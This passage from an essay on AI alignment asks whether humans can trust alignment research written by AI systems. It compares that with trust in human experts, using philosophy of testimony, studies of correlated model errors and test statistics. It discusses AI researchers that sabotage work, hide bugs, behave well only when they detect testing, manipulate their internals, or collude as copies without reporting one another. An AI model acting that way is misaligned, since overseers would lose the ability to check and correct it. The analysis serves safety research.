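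DirectedEvolution overlooks checks that are only partly reliable. Most reviews of research catch some mistakes and miss others, and passing such a review is weaker evidence that the work is sound if its author may be a saboteur. Carlsmith accepts that anyone who expects humans to solve alignment by themselves must think humans can evaluate each other's research well enough to recognise a solution. But that doesn't imply that humans could evaluate an AI's research equally well, because they usually know more about a human researcher than about an AI.

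### Trusting experts without checking them

Philosophers have studied how people can reasonably rely on experts whose work they can't check. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, after others had spent about as long building and improving the equipment. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. The authors were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

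This is a better counterexample to Wentworth's first reply than the iPhone. Nobody could have done every piece of the work, and the team had to make some of the equipment specially. It fits his remark about doctors better, because for each piece there were other people who could tell whether someone had done it badly.

Hardwig argues that someone can have good reasons to believe a claim just by having good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if they could never do the research or understand the evidence. Otherwise, he says, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational. He adds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. The regress of AI systems vouching for one another has to end in a similar way.

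Hardwig's account challenges the view that checking alone explains why science succeeds. He says scientists don't repeat each other's experiments unless an experiment is important and seems suspicious. Fraud horrifies them partly because it reminds them how much of their own work rests on results they haven't verified and couldn't verify. If he is right, human research works partly because most researchers are honest, and an AI whose work looks equally good isn't necessarily honest.

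He also says that a layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who seems to be lying or biased, but that bad faith matters less among colleagues, because they can test each other's arguments and will eventually discover it. People who read an AI's research are like colleagues when they can check the result and like laypeople when they can't. The AI's motives therefore matter most for the research that people are least able to evaluate.

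Hardwig later called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), objected that people often have evidence about which experts to believe, and listed five sources of it:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments;
- whether other experts agree;
- what qualified people think of the expert, including any formal credentials;
- whether the expert has an interest in a particular answer;
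- how often the expert has been right before.

Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, also rejects the idea that a layperson has no evidence, but agrees with Hardwig that experts depend on one another. Nearly everything on Goldman's list is evidence about the expert rather than the question. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes a choice between assessing the issue and assessing the people who testify about it, which is close to Carlsmith's distinction between output-focused and process-focused evaluation.

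Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether people in Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see who was right. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that the novice doesn't.

An AI could build the same kind of record by predicting the results of experiments. But there is no set date on which people will learn whether a model was scheming, and they might find out only when it does serious harm. Human alignment researchers have the same difficulty. Carlsmith notes that they disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which raises the question of whose standard an AI would have to meet to count as a top expert. Track records therefore favour neither humans nor AIs on the questions that matter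 most. Goldman calls his overall conclusion "decidedly mixed", since novices can sometimes identify the better expert but often can't.

### Where people usually have better grounds to trust humans

Human researchers have interests that can bias their work. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An alignment researcher with shares in an AI company may have a similar bias. But readers understand how money influences people, so they can find out who paid for a study and discount its conclusions accordingly.

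People know much less about what aims training might give an AI than about what aims a human colleague might have. A colleague may be selfish or careless, but is very unlikely to be secretly working towards something no human has ever wanted. Carlsmith considers whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks this might produce better-than-human researchers with human-like values by default, whereas building a trustworthy AI researcher probably requires some success in learning how to give an AI such values.

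**Independence.** Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If a thousand of them agree with him, a novice has no more reason to believe the guru than before. To show why, Goldman uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable some evidence is if a claim *H* is true and if it is false. Suppose experts X and Y both believe *H*. The ratio for their agreement is

[P(X believes *H* | *H* true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* false)] × [P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* true) / P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* false)].

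If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Y's opinion is evidence only if Y would sometimes have noticed X's mistake. Someone who agrees with X 80% of the time, regardless of the truth, is as uninformative as someone who always agrees.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One exception would be a careful person who looked at many gurus before choosing one, because the choice would be some evidence that the guru is reliable. But a copy of a model didn't choose which model to be a copy of, so this exception doesn't help a developer whose agents all run on one model. Comparing the agents' answers can still expose random errors, but not the blind spots they share.

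Two further studies support Goel and colleagues' finding that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known. The correlation between each pair of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong about the same questions and in the same direction. Some of the answers were probably in the models' training data, which may have distorted these figures.

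*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Two models guessing at random among the wrong answers to four-option questions would agree a third of the time. The two models had no publicly stated connection that the researchers knew of. Here too, more accurate models' errors were more strongly correlated.

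Human experts share biases too, and Goldman warns that a bias can affect a whole discipline. Forecasters, for example, read the same news and miss the same surprises. To show that automated researchers are less independent than human ones, someone would have to give both groups the same questions and compare their errors. The case against copies of a single model is much stronger, because copies are more alike than any two people.

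**Training for approval.** Scientists also want approval, and some write what referees like to read. But a scientist might receive a few hundred referee reports in a career, and can ignore any they think are wrong. Training directly changes a model after each of a very large number of graded attempts. Bowkis and colleagues claim that the pressure to please reviewers is therefore stronger on AI research than on human research. This is a difference of degree, and it depends on how the developer trained the model. It would be small for a model that learned mainly from proofs and other work that programs can check.

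**Volume and speed.** In most sciences the people who write papers also review them, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. AI agents can write more papers without adding human reviewers. If they multiplied a field's output by thirty and only humans reviewed it, each paper would get about a thirtieth of the attention. Developers can let AI systems do some of the reviewing, but then they also have to worry about whether those reviews are independent. A company could instead accept only as much AI research as its staff could review properly. That would remove this difference between human and AI researchers, but the company would lose much of the speed that made automation attractive.

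**Familiar errors.** Reviewers know to look for common human errors, such as small samples, misplaced minus signs and experiments that a tired student may have cut short, because they have made such mistakes themselves or seen others make them. They are less prepared for mistakes like the telltale file name. Partly for this reason, Bowkis and colleagues think AI-written alignment research could contain more errors after human review than comparable human research. Reviewers can learn a model's typical mistakes, and a checklist of them might help a great deal, but they would have to keep learning because each new generation of models may make different ones.

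Scientists who invent data can lose their jobs and reputations, and honest colleagues have reasons to report them. This doesn't prevent all fraud, but it makes honesty the safer choice for most people. A developer can retrain a model or stop using it, but nobody knows whether that prospect gives the model a reason to be honest or to hide its dishonesty better. DirectedEvolution said that humans and AI systems might differ in how well people can motivate them. A company can hold a human manager responsible for a model's report, but this helps only if the manager can tell whether the report is sound.

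### Where AI researchers are easier to assess

A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same task, change one detail at a time and compare the results. No employer could test a member of staff this way, because a person would remember the earlier tests and would probably refuse to take so many.

The more tests a researcher passes, the lower the rate of misbehaviour that remains plausible. Suppose a researcher, human or AI, misbehaves with probability *p* each time a certain kind of opportunity arises. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a manager has watched an employee behave well on ten such occasions, *p* could be about 26% and there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing that record. After 1,000 clean tests of a model, the corresponding limit is about 0.3%.

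The second figure is impressive only if the model can't distinguish the tests from the real opportunity. Employers have the same problem with a spy who behaves perfectly until the right moment. They rarely get enough observations for this calculation to matter, but it could easily mislead developers, because a very large number of clean results looks like strong evidence.

Developers can also look inside a model. Carlsmith considers an extreme case in which tools for reading a model's internals could show what it is trying to do. People would then have strong evidence that it was doing its best, even on research they couldn't evaluate. Weaker tools could also help, for example by ruling out some kinds of deception. No such tools exist for people, so managers have to judge their colleagues' intentions from what they say and do. Carlsmith warns, though, that some AI systems might be able to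 manipulate their own internal states.

Finally, a developer can control what information a model has. Besides withholding known answers from the training data, the developer can start a fresh copy that has no information about an earlier copy's work. That copy can then review the work without a bias toward protecting its author's reputation. Human reviewers often know whose paper they are reading, and sometimes compete with its author.

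### A capable team with unknown loyalties

Most of these comparisons assume that people know something about their human colleagues. To separate that knowledge from the fact that the colleagues are human, we can imagine a company that hires a team of alignment researchers it knows nothing about. The researchers are better at alignment research than anyone on the company's staff, but some may secretly work for a rival or a hostile government, and others may want the company's next model to fail.

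The company could still use much of their work. It could accept proofs that a computer had verified and training methods that passed tests the team had never seen. It could divide the team into groups that can't communicate and give them the same problem, or pay each group to find mistakes in the others' work. But it would be reckless to let the team write the final safety assessment for a powerful model and deploy the model because the assessment was convincing. In Carlsmith's example of the employee who hides bugs on purpose, the employer's review can still work if there is separate evidence about whether the employee is likely to do that, but here the company has no such evidence.

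These are almost the same precautions that people recommend for untrusted AI researchers. So people trust ordinary colleagues because they have years of evidence about them and about human beings in general, not because those colleagues are human. When most of that evidence is missing, the regress objection applies to people too, and the company can't ask this team to develop the method for deciding whether the team is loyal and then simply believe the result.

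Even these strangers would differ from a group of AI agents that are copies of one model, because if the strangers' loyalties are independent, some of them are probably loyal and could report what the others do. If one copy is disloyal, the other copies probably are too, and none would report it. So for the same risk per member, the human team is more likely than the group of copies to contain a saboteur, but the copies are more likely to get away with sabotage.

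On the other hand, the company could learn more about the copies than about the strangers if it had time. It could test the copies thousands of times and examine their internals, while the strangers could keep their secrets for years. Which group it should prefer depends on how good those tests are, and therefore on the current state of alignment research.

The comparison with humans therefore shows that the objection fails as a claim of impossibility. People often have good grounds to rely on colleagues whose motives they know only roughly, so premise 2 can't be true as a general rule about trust. Supporters could reply that humans can't be trusted to solve alignment either, but then, as Byrnes pointed out, they have no argument for preferring human research.

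A weaker version of the objection survives. The less people can check a piece of research, the more they need to know about whoever produced it, and they currently tend to know less about an AI's aims than about a human colleague's. This gives developers a reason to apply stronger checks to AI researchers and to delay relying on them for work that nobody can check. That reason could weaken as evidence about models improves. With good enough tools for reading a model's internals, a company might one day know more about the aims of its AI researchers than about those of its staff.
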